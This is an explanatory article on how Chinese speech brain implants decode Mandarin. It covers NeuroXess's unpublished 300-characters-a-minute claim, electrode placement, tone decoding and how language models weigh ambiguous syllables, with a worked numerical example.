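# Language models in Chinese speech brain implants (2026)

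## What did Chinese brain-implant firms report in May 2026?

In May 2026 NeuroXess, a Shanghai company that makes brain implants, said it had turned one person's brain signals into Mandarin Chinese at 300 characters a minute. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that the person had epilepsy and that the company has not published the result.

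The device behind the claim is a brain-computer interface (BCI), which records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or sound. Some BCIs are worn on the scalp, while others, including speech implants, use electrodes that a surgeon places inside the skull. Speech implants are designed to work out what a person is trying to say, and are intended for people who have lost their voice to disease or stroke. Because the recorded signals are noisy and many Mandarin words sound alike, Chinese teams have paired their implants with language models, which estimate how probable a sequence of words or characters is.

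### What NeuroXess has and has not disclosed

A fuller account of the figure came the following month, when NeuroXess's founder, Tao Hu, gave an interview about the company's factory plans. China Daily's *NeuroXess eyes mass BCI production with new unit coming online in H2* gives the speed as more than 300 characters a minute, roughly twice the pace of ordinary speech, and attributes it to a 2025 trial with Huashan Hospital in Shanghai. In that trial, patients in Shanghai and Fuzhou held what the company described as the first long-distance "thought conversation" between two people, with the output as text. This is probably the result NeuroXess announced in May, though Inside BCI mentions a single patient and China Daily does not say who reached the speed.

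The reported dates are hard to reconcile. A City News Service profile of Tao Hu places a remote thought-based conversation between two users in 2024, not 2025. At a forum in late 2025, according to Xu in *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface*, Tao Hu was still suggesting that BCIs combined with AI models could eventually let patients communicate at roughly 300 words a minute. He may have meant everyday use by patients, with a single fast trial already completed, or the trial may have taken place later in 2025 than the forum; a published paper would settle this.

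A paper would also have to give the vocabulary, which is the most important missing detail. Suppose a system only has to recognise which of five known sentences a person has in mind, each ten characters long, and the person gets through one every two seconds. The system would produce 300 characters a minute by making just 30 five-way choices. That is about 1.2 bits a second, less than a quarter of the 5.2 bits a second that NeuroXess reports for a paralysed man moving a cursor with another of its implants. There is no evidence that the company ran its test this way, but it is plausible, because its one published Mandarin study used a fixed set of five sentences. A speed measured with a fixed set of sentences isn't comparable to one from an open-vocabulary test, in which the person may say anything.

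Neither Inside BCI nor China Daily gives an error rate for the 300-character result. The usual measure for Chinese is the character error rate (CER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the number of characters in the correct text. Speed means little without it, since almost any decoder will go faster if its makers accept more mistakes. It is also unknown whether the "conversation" involved reading prompts off a screen or making up replies, which is harder for the system to decode.

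It is also unclear whether the person spoke aloud. The phrase "thought conversation" suggests silence, but NeuroXess's publicity has used such language loosely before. China Daily describes the participant in the company's late-2024 trial as producing spoken Chinese "through thought", but ALS News Today's *BCI technology may give voice to Mandarin speakers with paralysis* explains that this woman, who was 43 and had epilepsy, could speak normally and spent hours saying Mandarin sounds while the sensors recorded her. Speaking aloud helps the engineers a great deal because a microphone captures exactly when each syllable begins, so they can match every stretch of brain signal to a known sound. People who can no longer speak can't provide such a recording, and a speed reached by a fluent speaker may not carry over to them.

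City News Service also says NeuroXess releases results only through clinical data, but clinical data for the 300-character figure have not yet appeared.

### Why the brain still produces speech signals

A strip of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, controls speech by sending commands to the muscles of the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box, and nerve cells further down relay them. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and a stroke in the brainstem can cut the route in a single day. Either can cause anarthria, the inability to articulate speech. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (2025), the study that NeuroXess and Huashan published in Science Advances, identifies people with anarthria as the intended users of speech BCIs. Lu Junfeng, a neurosurgeon at Huashan, told reporters in November 2026 that ALS gradually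 takes away movement and speech while the patient's mind stays clear and the senses sharp (新华网, *脑机接口为渐冻症患者守住表达权利 新技术带来新希望*, 2026). Such a person can still try to speak, and the attempt still triggers the commands.

Those commands might not have stayed readable for long, because ALS also attacks motor cells in the cortex. The best evidence that they can comes from a man with ALS and severe paralysis who used an implant from the University of California, Davis for more than 3,800 hours. He produced 183,060 sentences with it, at a reported sentence accuracy of 92% (刘, 张 and 何, *脑机接口新突破！为重度瘫痪和语言障碍患者重建沟通能力*, 2026). A team at the University of California, San Francisco worked with three people whose limbs and vocal tracts were paralysed. It used one implant over the sensorimotor cortex, the region that governs movement and touch, to pick up both attempted speech and attempted gestures such as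 a shrug or a nod (科技日报, *单个脑机接口装置同步解码言语与手势*, 2026). These implants need a working cortex, so one placed over speech areas destroyed by a stroke would have much less to record.

### From electrodes to a voice

A speech implant first records brain signals through electrodes. Each recording site is a channel, so a 256-channel implant delivers 256 signals at once. NeuroXess lays a thin, flexible sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain. StairMed, another Shanghai company, threads very soft electrodes into the tissue, and the Beinao team in Beijing places its electrodes outside the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. Electrodes closer to the nerve cells generally record sharper signals but require more intrusive surgery.

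Software then extracts the informative features from the raw voltages. For electrodes on the brain's surface, these are largely in the high-gamma band, the fast fluctuations between 70 and 150 hertz. Xinhua's *Brain-computer interface makes breakthrough by deciphering Chinese speech in brain* (2025) explains that activity in this band carries detailed information about movement and sensation.

These features go to the neural decoder, a network that engineers train on the patient's own attempts to say known words or syllables. For each moment, the decoder outputs probabilities for possible sounds, not a sentence. It might give a syllable a 60% chance of being one sound and a 25% chance of being another. In *西湖大学走出的脑机接口团队 成功解码中文脑电波*, 童 (2026) reports that a start-up from Westlake University in Hangzhou, for instance, decodes each syllable's initial (the opening consonant), final (the remainder)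 and tone (the pitch pattern that separates syllables that otherwise sound alike), then uses a language model to assemble characters.

A language model helps choose between words that sound similar. In *he shui*, written without tones, *he* might be the word for "drink", "and" or "river", and *shui* might be "water", "sleep" or "who". After "I want to", only "drink water" makes a likely sentence, so a language model will rank it far above "river sleep" even where the brain signal hardly separates the two. This requires computing power and time. *FETTUCCINE* (Pandarinath, 2026) describes the language models in current English-language speech implants as a major bottleneck for use outside the laboratory, with delays that vary so much that users cannot reliably take part in natural conversation.

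The text finally appears on a screen or goes to a speech synthesiser. 李 and 王 (2026) report in *国内首例汉语双靶点脑机接口临床试验成功* that the synthesiser in the StairMed and Huashan trial imitates the patient's voice from before her illness. A listener hears a fluent, familiar voice even when the decoder's confidence in a word is very low.

### The groups

NeuroXess has completed more than 50 early clinical cases, most of them exploratory, and raised 700 million yuan in October 2026 (TechNode, *Brain-computer interface startup NeuroXess raises RMB 700 million in Series B funding*, 2026). Its product furthest along in development is an implant meant to restore hand movement, not speech, and it entered a special regulatory review in July (Qi, *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*, 2026).

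StairMed, which two researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-founded, mainly runs trials that let people with paralysed limbs control a computer cursor. *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes one participant who now handles phone calls for an e-commerce business. StairMed and Huashan first announced their speech work on 26 November 2026, reporting that a woman with ALS could communicate through two StairMed implants in open-ended tests. They have not published their figures either.

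The Beinao-1 implant comes from NeuCyber, a state-backed Beijing company whose founder, Luo Minmin, also directs a public brain-research institute, according to Tao Zihui (2026) in *China's brain-computer interface industry*. Surgeons implanted it in a 67-year-old woman with ALS in March 2025 to decode a limited set of Chinese words.

The Shanghai start-up INSIDE and the Yansi Institute of Brain-like Artificial Intelligence appear in separate reports of what looks like one project with Huashan. The Shanghai government's *Breakthrough in brain-computer interface gives voice to the voiceless* (2025) describes ten epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes who read 54 Chinese characters aloud for 100 minutes. China Daily credits INSIDE with a system that extended from the characters it was trained on to 1,951 common words.

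Neuracle sells NEO, an implantable BCI that Chinese regulators approved for the market in March 2026. NEO reads the user's intention to grasp and closes an air-driven glove around their paralysed hand, according to China Daily's *Policy, venture capital powering commercial rollouts* (2026). It does not decode speech, so its approval does not show how well any speech implant works.

Huashan Hospital has worked with NeuroXess, StairMed and INSIDE, and several of its researchers took part in both NeuroXess's published study and StairMed's trial. A headline about "the Huashan implant" could therefore refer to any of three quite different devices.

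### Four things that reports call a "large model"

News reports on these projects use the term "large model" loosely, for at least four kinds of software. These do very different jobs, so readers who confuse them will credit the wrong part of the system.

One is a large language model (LLM), a neural network with billions of parameters trained on very large amounts of text. The neural decoder supplies candidate sounds or words, and the LLM selects the version that reads as sensible Chinese. The StairMed and Huashan team describes this arrangement. Inside BCI reports that the team's system uses a Chinese-made LLM, which the team did not name, to resolve ambiguous words.

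Developers can also train an LLM further to turn syllables directly into characters. They show it strings of syllables, some with the kinds of mistakes a neural decoder makes, alongside the correct sentences. This matters when judging a result, because a model trained this way can correct far more decoding errors than one that only chooses between finished candidates. Inside BCI does not describe how the StairMed team prepared its LLM, so that system could also be of this type. Tao Hu's remarks to China Daily do not mention such a model.

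A brain-signal foundation model learns from neural recordings, not text. Engineers pretrain it on data from many people so that it picks up patterns their brains share, then adapt it to a new patient with less data than a decoder trained from scratch would need. INSIDE's work fits this description. Xinhua's *Mind-machine tech leaps from lab to life, powering up future industry* (2025) calls INSIDE's system a "ChatGPT-like model for EEG data" and reports that it recognises Mandarin phonemes with over 83% accuracy. The comparison with ChatGPT is loose, because the model identifies sounds, and a network can do that well without information about which sentences are likely. (EEG usually means recordings from the scalp, but the patients in the Shanghai trial had electrodes inside the skull.) Tao Hu seems to have something similar in mind when he calls large AI models an "operating system upgrade"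 for BCIs. According to China Daily, he argues that decoding used to require weeks of calibration for each patient and that AI now lets it carry over from one patient to the next.

The last is a chatbot that replies to the decoded text. In January 2025 NeuroXess announced the world's first "mind-to-AI large model" dialogue, and Xinhua describes a company video in which the patient controls a digital avatar and interacts with an AI model. The chatbot receives the patient's words only after they have been decoded, as if she had typed them. A fluent reply is not evidence that the decoding was good, because chatbots cope well with garbled messages.

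NeuroXess has not disclosed which of these, if any, contributed to the 300 characters a minute. It did disclose this for its late-2024 trial, in which China Daily reports an accuracy of 71.5% for single syllables "without assistance from a language model". The newspaper does not say this about the faster result. A language model may have predicted some of those characters, but nobody outside the company can estimate how many without the paper.

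## How does brain activity become Mandarin syllables?

A language model can only work with the syllables that the neural decoder gives it, so a speech implant's performance depends first on how well it distinguishes Mandarin sounds. Chinese teams have made different choices at almost every step, from where to place the electrodes to which parts of a syllable the decoder tries to recognise. They differ most over tones. One group left tones out of its decoder, while another used a separate brain implant for them.

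### Where the electrodes sit

Nerve cells signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode can pick out one cell's spikes only from a fraction of a millimetre away. At greater distances it records the combined activity of thousands of cells, which is less detailed but easier to collect over a wide area.

| Position | What the electrodes record | Who uses it for Mandarin |
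|---|---|---|
| Outside the dura | Blended activity of large groups of cells, weakened by the membrane | NeuCyber, in Beinao-1 |
| On the surface of the cortex | Blended activity beneath each contact, across several centimetres | NeuroXess and Huashan |
| On thin threads within the cortex | Spikes from single cells or small clusters, across a small area | StairMed and Huashan |
| On depth probes | Blended activity at scattered points, some far below the surface | Hospital teams studying people with epilepsy |

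China Daily describes Beinao-1, which has 128 channels, as semi-invasive, meaning the surgeon opens the skull but leaves the dura intact. The NeuroXess sheet has 256 contacts, each 1.3 millimetres wide and 3 millimetres from the next, so a square sheet would span about 4.5 centimetres. In the trial reported in *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, the sheet reached from the temporal lobe, which processes sound, to the lower part of the strip that drives the mouth and throat.

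StairMed's threads cover less of the brain but record more detail. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's BCI pioneers forge distinct paths to decode the brain* (2025), each electrode is about a hundredth of the width of a human hair, which should limit tissue damage and the immune response. Wei's *Brain-computer interface gives hope to paralyzed people* (2025) describes a StairMed device with 64 electrodes, which its first user used to play chess and racing games. The speech trial records from 256 channels in each of two brain areas.

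Depth probes are thin rods with contacts along their length, which doctors use to find where a patient's seizures start. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards unified brain-to-text decoding across speech production and perception*, recorded from 12 such patients, who had between 7 and 17 probes each. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Inspired Brain-to-Sentence Decoder for Logosyllabic Language*, recorded from four. In both studies, doctors placed the probes to treat epilepsy, so whether one passed through a speech area was a matter of chance. But the probes let Feng and colleagues record from structures deep in the brain, which in one participant gave better results than the cortex.

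Nobody has compared these positions for Mandarin in the same person. The surface and depth recordings come from epilepsy patients who could speak, whereas StairMed's come from a woman with ALS whose husband could understand only about a fifth of what she said.

### From voltages to probabilities

The raw voltage at a surface electrode combines slow rhythms shared across large brain regions and faster fluctuations from nearby cells. The strength of the fluctuations in the high-gamma band rises and falls with local nerve-cell activity, so a decoder needs only their strength at each electrode from moment to moment, not the fluctuations themselves.

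The NeuroXess system works this out while the person is speaking. It samples each channel 15,000 times a second, subtracts the signal that all channels share and filters out 50-hertz interference from the mains supply. It then keeps frequencies from 70 to 170 hertz, a slightly wider band than usual, and averages the band's strength over a 50-millisecond window. The window moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time, so each channel yields 100 values a second. The software then rescales each channel using its average and spread on earlier days, which stops a naturally strong channel from dominating the others.

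Once the software detects the start of a syllable, it takes the brain activity from 300 milliseconds before that point to 700 milliseconds after it. It includes the earlier activity because the brain sends commands to the muscles before any sound comes out. About 250 usable channels produce some 25,000 numbers per syllable, which go into two networks, one that identifies the syllable without its tone and one that identifies the tone.

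Each is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes values in sequence and retains information from earlier ones. The last layer of the syllable network scores each of 394 syllables and converts the scores into probabilities. To train the network, engineers give it recordings of known syllables and adjust its internal weights to raise the probability of the correct answer. The participant recorded about nine hours of training data, reading most syllables 30 or 60 times. The network's top choice was then right 71.2% of the time, compared with about 0.25% for guessing. When the team trained it on only five repetitions of each syllable, accuracy fell to 20.4%.

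Yuan and colleagues relied more on the network. They kept everything between 0.5 and 200 hertz and trained a convolutional network, which looks for small recurring patterns across channels and time. It beat the best of three other designs by about six percentage points on initials and eight on finals. NeuroXess and Huashan found the opposite, with their plain LSTM beating a version that added convolutional layers. Both teams had only hours of data from each person, so the best design may depend more on the particular recordings than on any general advantage.

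NeuroXess's live sentence test also used a microphone to detect when each syllable began. The team later built a detector that finds the start from brain signals alone, with a delay of 210 milliseconds. The NeuroXess paper describes it as reliable even for silent articulation, based on data from two people with epilepsy. Feng and colleagues used recordings of each participant's voice during training to teach the network which tones and finals sound alike. They suggest that synthetic speech could replace those recordings for people who cannot speak, but they have not tried it.

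### What earlier systems did

A decade ago, researchers made many of these choices by hand. In *Brain-to-text*, Herff and colleagues (2015) decoded English from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Seven epilepsy patients read political speeches, fan fiction and children's rhymes aloud while speech-recognition software marked where each consonant and vowel began and ended. The group then built a separate statistical model of the brain activity for each sound, as it explains in *Automatic Speech Recognition from Neural Signals*. To decode a new recording, the decoder compared each short slice of signal with every model.

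The method worked, but only on a very small scale. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) gives its best word error rate (WER) as about 25%, in one participant and with a dictionary of ten words. A slice-by-slice classifier captures little of how activity changes over time, yet the activity for a given sound depends on what comes before and after it. Simple classifiers are now used mainly as a baseline. Feng and colleagues, for example, compared their own networks with a support vector machine, which separates categories by drawing boundaries between them.

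Later systems learned the features and the timing together. He and colleagues describe a 2020 English-language system by Makin and colleagues that converted the brain activity for a whole sentence directly into text, with a word error rate of about 3% in the best participant and no separate language model. But the participants read from a closed set of 50 sentences, and the network had been trained on other readings of every one. A powerful network can do very well on such a test by recognising whole sentences, even if it cannot decode new ones.

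The Chinese decoders use modern networks, but the published ones still classify one syllable at a time. This works partly because the participants left gaps between syllables. NeuroXess's participant read word by word with deliberate pauses. Yuan and colleagues allowed three seconds for each character, which limits a speaker to 20 characters a minute, and Feng and colleagues allowed about two seconds. In ordinary speech, the mouth prepares the next syllable while it finishes the current one, so a one-second window would contain parts of several syllables.

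### Why decoders need recalibration

Engineers train a decoder on a person's brain signals, but those signals later change, a problem called drift. Electrodes shift slightly, tissue reacts to them, and the brain's background activity varies from day to day. Engineers correct for drift by recalibrating the decoder. The user tries to say some known words, and the software adjusts the network to fit the new signals.

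Drift affects some electrodes more than others. He and colleagues write that arrays inside the cortex often need frequent recalibration, while surface and depth electrodes still need rigorous long-term testing. StairMed places its electrodes inside the cortex, where the stability problem is best known, but uses soft threads meant to reduce it. There is little evidence yet on whether the threads do so for speech, because the first patient received her implants only in September 2026. Inside BCI reports that the trial will follow four participants for 12 months each.

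NeuroXess and Huashan saw very little drift and no significant loss of channels, but they recorded for only 11 days. They trained on data from the first ten days and tested sentences on the last day. Their paper cites an American trial in which a person with ALS used a speech BCI for three months without recalibration, so longer stability is possible.

Some of the change comes from users, who adapt their brain activity when they see what a decoder produces, sometimes in ways that improve its accuracy (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026, *From Neurons to Conversation*). Lu Junfeng, the Huashan neurosurgeon, compares this to learning to ride a bicycle. He also expects the decoder to become more stable as it gets more training data, 江 (2026) reports in *“我的生活有奔头了”，中国学者让渐冻症患者“说话”*.

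More data from other people may help less. Feng and colleagues found that pooling recordings across people and days did not bring gains comparable to those language models get from more text, because the signals differ too much. This is a reason to be cautious about Tao Hu's claim that decoding now carries over from one patient to the next. When NeuroXess published its speech study in November 2025, it was still proposing a shared model for several patients as future work.

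### The sounds a Mandarin decoder has to recognise

Mandarin has tens of thousands of characters, far too many for a network to learn one by one from brain signals. Every Chinese team therefore decodes pronunciation first and uses a language model to choose the characters. This is practical because Mandarin has few distinct syllables. Each character is pronounced as one syllable, with none of the consonant clusters found in English words like "strengths".

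In Pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Roman letters, *zhong* consists of the initial *zh* and the final *ong*. Feng and colleagues count 21 initials and 35 finals. Many of the 735 possible pairs never occur, and a few syllables, such as *ai*, have no initial. Ignoring tone, Mandarin has about 400 syllables. Yuan and colleagues count 416, and the NeuroXess team counts 418. Not every syllable occurs in all four tones, so there are more than 1,200 tonal syllables, or 1,298 by the NeuroXess team's count.

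A syllable can be ambiguous even when its tone is known. *Jiā*, with a high, level tone, is the pronunciation of more than 20 characters, including those for "family", "plus" and "good". A decoder that identified every tonal syllable would still need a way to choose the right characters.

Besides its four main tones, Mandarin has a light "neutral" tone, whose pitch depends on the syllable before it. Some syllables have this tone, including several very common grammatical particles. Feng and colleagues excluded it from their decoder, and the NeuroXess and Yuan decoders also distinguish only four tones.

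### Whole syllables or their parts?

The NeuroXess team trained its network to recognise whole syllables. The team argues that Mandarin syllables are so short that one wrong consonant or vowel usually produces another real syllable, which leaves a language model with no obvious mistake to correct. In English, by contrast, a wrong sound in a long word often produces a non-word that software can reject.

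This argument is weaker than it seems, because a whole-syllable decoder's mistakes are also real syllables. A better reason may be that initials and finals affect each other. The *i* in *shi* requires a curled-back tongue, while the *i* in *ji* is close to the vowel in "see". A whole-syllable network can learn each syllable as a single pattern, but a network for finals has to put two different movements under one label.

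The disadvantage of a whole-syllable network is the amount of training it needs. It can't output a syllable that wasn't in its training data, so the participant had to read nearly every syllable many times, which is hard for someone with ALS who tires quickly. Accuracy held up well as the list grew from 50 to 350 syllables, so the difficulty is in collecting the recordings rather than choosing between so many options.

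Yuan and colleagues decode initials and finals separately, which lets the software assemble new syllables from familiar parts. They tested this on two participants, who trained on 60 toneless syllables and then read sentences containing 17 others. On the unseen syllables, the network identified 71.42% of initials but only 40.60% of finals. If the errors were independent, it would have got both parts right about 29% of the time. The training material covered just 11 initials and 15 finals, so the decoder could not produce syllables containing any others.

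Feng and colleagues split the syllable into initial, final and tone, and had four participants read each of 407 syllables three to five times. Their networks decoded finals so poorly that the team sorted them into 11 groups of similar sounds, and even then the top choice was right at most 25.10% of the time. For initials, the top choice was right 14.65% to 41.07% of the time, depending on the participant, yet the team reports that the correct initial was among the top three choices in at least 95% of cases for every participant. These figures are hard to reconcile, because in the weakest participant the second or third choice would have to be right at least 40% of the time, far more often than the first.

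No published study has compared the two approaches on the same recordings. The 71.2% for whole syllables came from one woman with a dense grid over her speech areas, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform with Yuan and colleagues' scattered probes. StairMed and Huashan describe one processing stream for syllables and another for tones, but have not said whether the syllable stream recognises whole syllables or parts.

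### Should a decoder include tones?

The syllable *ma* means "mother" with a high, level pitch, "hemp" with a rising one, "horse" with one that dips and "scold" with one that falls. Context often makes the tone obvious, but not always. *Mǎi* means "buy" and *mài* means "sell", so without tones, "I want to buy a house" and "I want to sell a house" look identical.

Yuan and colleagues trained their network to classify the four tones. When participants spoke, it was right 58.01% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. In four of the 12 participants, it was less accurate on tones than on initials or finals, even though those have more than ten options each.

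The team then tested how tones affected its list of candidate sentences. The software builds this list with beam search, which works through a sentence one syllable at a time and keeps only the most probable sequences, ending with 20. The list contained the exact syllable sequence in 27.65% of trials without tones, but only 7.69% with them. Adding tones also reduced the share of reasonably good candidates, those with fewer than 30% of syllables wrong, from 28.23% to 10.09%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that tones did more harm than good and left them out.

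The comparison makes tones look worse than they are, because a tonal sequence counts as exact only if every tone is also right. At 58% accuracy per tone, and assuming independent errors, the top choices for all seven tones in a seven-character sentence would be right only about 2% of the time. Including tones also leaves less room in the list for alternative initials and finals. If three characters each have two plausible tones, one toneless sequence becomes eight tonal ones, which take up eight of the 20 places.

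A decoder could avoid both problems by building the list without tones, then using the tone probabilities to decide between sentences that are otherwise equally likely. Yuan and colleagues did not report testing this, or compare the final text with and without tones. They showed that their language model could often work without tones, but not that tones carry no useful information.

Feng and colleagues passed their tone network's three most probable tones to the language model, rather than only one, because the network's top choice was right just 38% to 53% of the time. The correct tone was among the three in 85% to 98% of cases. Since three tones picked at random from the four would include the right one 75% of the time, most of the benefit would have to come from the probabilities attached to each tone, which the team also passed on.

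### Does electrode placement explain the disagreement?

Tones come from the larynx, where muscles stretch the vocal folds to raise the pitch and slacken them to lower it. In *Neural control of lexical tone production in human laryngeal motor cortex*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the brain signals behind these movements. They placed dense electrode grids on the brains of eight Mandarin speakers during surgery and had them repeat syllables such as *ma* and *mi* in all four tones. On average, activity differed between tones at only 14.2% of the sites active during speech. Almost all the sites that controlled tone were in two small areas: an upper part of the laryngeal motor cortex, on both sides of the brain, and a lower part, on the left side only.

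Some brain sites became more active when the pitch had to go up and others when it had to go down, but none responded to just one tone. Stimulating different places with a weak current raised or lowered the speaker's pitch. A rising tone needs a brief downward command followed by an upward one. A tone decoder therefore needs several electrodes in the right places and has to track the order in which the sites become active.

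This makes it likely that placement accounts for part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' probes were placed where each participant's epilepsy care required, and tone accuracy ranged from about 35% to over 90% across participants. If tones were just hard to read from the brain, results should have been poor in everyone. But the team did not break down its tone results by probe position, so it is unclear whether the participants with high accuracy had contacts near the laryngeal areas.

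In the NeuroXess study, the tone network was right 69.1% of the time, although the sheet covered the laryngeal cortex only partly. However, the participant practised each syllable mainly through one character, so each syllable nearly always had the same tone. A network that recognised the syllable could learn which tone went with it without using any pitch signal. The syllable network was right 71.2% of the time, so this shortcut alone could account for the whole tone result. The shortcut would have been less useful with Yuan and colleagues' material, because most of their syllables appeared in two or more tones.

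In *A brain-to-text framework for decoding natural tonal sentences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported the highest tone accuracy of all, 93%, and a WER of 21% for whole sentences, using surface electrodes in five people. This shows that tones can be decoded accurately from brain signals in connected speech, at least under favourable conditions. But the test had just ten sentences and 40 characters, and the team analysed the recordings afterwards. A decoder could also use the same shortcut here, because with so few characters, a good guess at the syllable or sentence leaves few possible tones.

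Lu and colleagues' participants said the same syllables in every tone, which rules out the shortcut, and the results were more modest. A classifier choosing between two tones was right 66.7% of the time at best, where guessing would give 50%. It used only 100 milliseconds of signal at a time, but a tone unfolds over a whole syllable, so a decoder with a longer window should do better. Still, tones are hard to identify even with well-placed electrodes. In Feng and colleagues' study, a simple classifier using the pitch from a recording of one participant's voice identified the tone only 57.51% of the time.

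### Why StairMed and Huashan added a second implant

The two-implant design follows from this research. Lu Junfeng and Li Yuanning, who led the 2023 study of the laryngeal cortex and supervised the work on tonal sentences, also helped design the StairMed trial. 陈 (2026) reports in *脑机接口新技术帮渐冻症患者“说”话* that one implant picks up the movements that form consonants and vowels, and the other picks up the movements that produce tone. Both implants are on the left side of the brain, but the team has not published their exact positions. The laryngeal motor cortex is the obvious target for the tone implant.

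The team presents the second implant as a response to Mandarin, but the choice of electrode is also part of the reason. A surface sheet several centimetres wide can cover the areas for the tongue, lips and larynx at once, if the surgeon positions it well. StairMed's threads sample a much smaller patch, so an implant in the best place for consonants and vowels could miss most of the tone signals. Decoding Mandarin speech therefore doesn't necessarily require two implants, though it may well when the implants use threads.

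Results in English suggest that even threads or needles might work with less. Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* describes a man whose implant, with electrodes in the motor cortex, let him change pitch to ask a question, stress chosen words and sing. The electrodes evidently picked up some pitch commands. But English speakers use pitch mostly to shape a phrase, whereas Mandarin requires the right pitch contour on almost every syllable.

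StairMed and Huashan could measure the value of their second implant by decoding the same recordings with and without the tone signals. They have not published such a comparison. High accuracy for the complete system wouldn't show how much the second implant helps, because the large language model behind the decoder may be able to infer many tones from context. The teams on either side of the disagreement also overlap, since Mao Ying, the president of Huashan Hospital, co-authored the study that left tones out and is one of the leaders of the trial that uses a second implant for them.

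The tone implant may have a further advantage for people who cannot speak. People hear themselves when they talk aloud, and *Human cortical encoding of pitch in tonal and non-tonal languages* describes how the upper part of the temporal lobe processes the tones a listener hears. NeuroXess's sheet covered this region, which also contained many of the sites that responded to both speaking and listening in Yuan and colleagues' study. A decoder trained on such signals may partly be recognising the sound of the speaker's own voice, and would lose that help when the person is silent. The signals in the laryngeal motor cortex don't have this weakness, since Lu and colleagues could tell tones apart up to 300 milliseconds before the voice began.

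It is less clear how strong these signals remain when a person recites words silently and the larynx produces no pitch. Lu and colleagues studied only speech aloud. *Chinese-Specific Speech Imagery Coding Using High-Density ECoG*, a study that began in March 2026 at the Second Affiliated Hospital, School of Medicine, Zhejiang University, aims to test this. It will use surface electrodes to record brain activity in 50 people as they imagine speaking Mandarin, including its tones.

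## How does a language model turn uncertain syllables into sentences?

NeuroXess's network identified the right syllable 71.2% of the time, but the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the sentence. If each syllable independently has a 71.2% chance of being right, the network would get about a quarter of four-syllable sentences completely right, and only about 3% of ten-syllable ones. To get 90% of ten-syllable sentences completely right, it would have to identify about 99% of syllables correctly.

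Real errors tend to cluster, for instance when a participant tires, so probably more sentences are decoded correctly than this calculation predicts. But measurements show the same effect. The network that Yuan and colleagues chose was only modestly more accurate on initials and finals than the next best design, but the exact syllable sequence was among its top 20 candidates in 27.65% of trials, compared with 12.86% for the other design. English decoders have the same problem with words. *iPhoneme* (2026) reports a system that gets 92.14% of phonemes (individual consonants and vowels) right but only 73.39% of words, roughly as expected if a typical word had four phonemes.

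Even a perfect syllable sequence does not determine the text, because many Chinese characters share the same syllable. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* reports about 3,500 common characters, an average of eight per toneless syllable, and some syllables have dozens. Ten correct syllables with eight possible characters each could be written as about a billion different strings of characters. In English, the sounds of a word usually narrow the choice to one spelling or a few.

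### The rule for choosing a sentence

The software has to weigh the brain signal against what people are likely to say. It looks for the text with the highest value of

P(signals | text) × P(text)^λ

The first term is the probability of recording these signals if the person was trying to say that text. The neural decoder produces a value for each syllable, and the software multiplies these values across the sentence. The language model provides P(text), the probability of the text before considering the brain signal. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much weight the language model gets. At λ = 0 it has no effect, at λ = 1 the two terms have equal weight, and above 1 the language model has more.

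A neural decoder actually outputs the reverse of the first term, which is the probability of each syllable given the signals. The two are proportional if the person practised every syllable equally often, as in the larger of Yuan and colleagues' two training sets, where each syllable appeared 15 times. NeuroXess's participant read some syllables twice as often as others, so a network trained on her recordings will tend to give those syllables higher probabilities when the signal is unclear. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each probability by that syllable's share of the training data.

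### Water or sleep?

Suppose a woman has said *wo yao*, "I want", and tries to say one more syllable. The neural decoder gives *shui* a probability of 0.50, *sui* 0.35 and *shu* 0.15. The language model then rates four characters that could come next. The numbers in this example are invented, and λ is 1.

| Character | Syllable | Neural decoder | Language model | Share of total score | Language model, late at night | Share of total score, late at night |
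|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 水 (water) | *shui* | 0.50 | 0.03 | 57% | 0.01 | 14% |
| 睡 (sleep) | *shui* | 0.50 | 0.02 | 38% | 0.06 | 82% |
| 书 (book) | *shu* | 0.15 | 0.01 | 6% | 0.01 | 4% |
| 岁 (years of age) | *sui* | 0.35 | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.1% |

"Water" scores 0.50 × 0.03 = 0.015. The four scores add up to about 0.0265, so "I want water" is the most likely sentence, at about 57%. The decoder's second choice, *sui*, ends up with almost no probability because hardly anyone says "I want years of age".

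If the language model is also told that it is late at night, it might lower "water" to 0.01 and raise "sleep" to 0.06. "I want to sleep" then wins with about 82%, on the same brain signal. "Water" and "sleep" share a toneless syllable, so the neural decoder gives them equal support and the choice depends entirely on the language model. Changing λ would widen or narrow the gap but could not reverse it. Separating the two words from the brain signal would require a reliable tone decoder.

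Some evidence suggests that this kind of context helps real systems. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes a decoder that combines recordings from outside the skull with an LLM. Decoding was better with a prompt describing the words as a patient's communication than with more generic prompts. That is a much broader hint than the time of night, and the gain depends on people in the test saying the sort of thing patients usually say.

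### How much should the language model count?

The weight matters most when the candidates have different syllables. Suppose the woman wants a book, and the neural decoder gives *shu* 0.70 and *shui* 0.30. With the daytime language model and λ = 1, "water" scores 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.009 and "book" scores 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. She gets "water", although the decoder rated *shu* more than twice as likely as *shui*. At λ = 0.5, the language model's three-to-one advantage for "water" shrinks to about 1.7 to one, and "book" wins. "Water" wins only when λ is above about 0.77.

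Engineers usually try several values on sentences whose correct text they know, then keep the one that produces the fewest errors. The best value therefore depends on how accurate the decoder is for each person and how closely the test sentences resemble the language model's training text.

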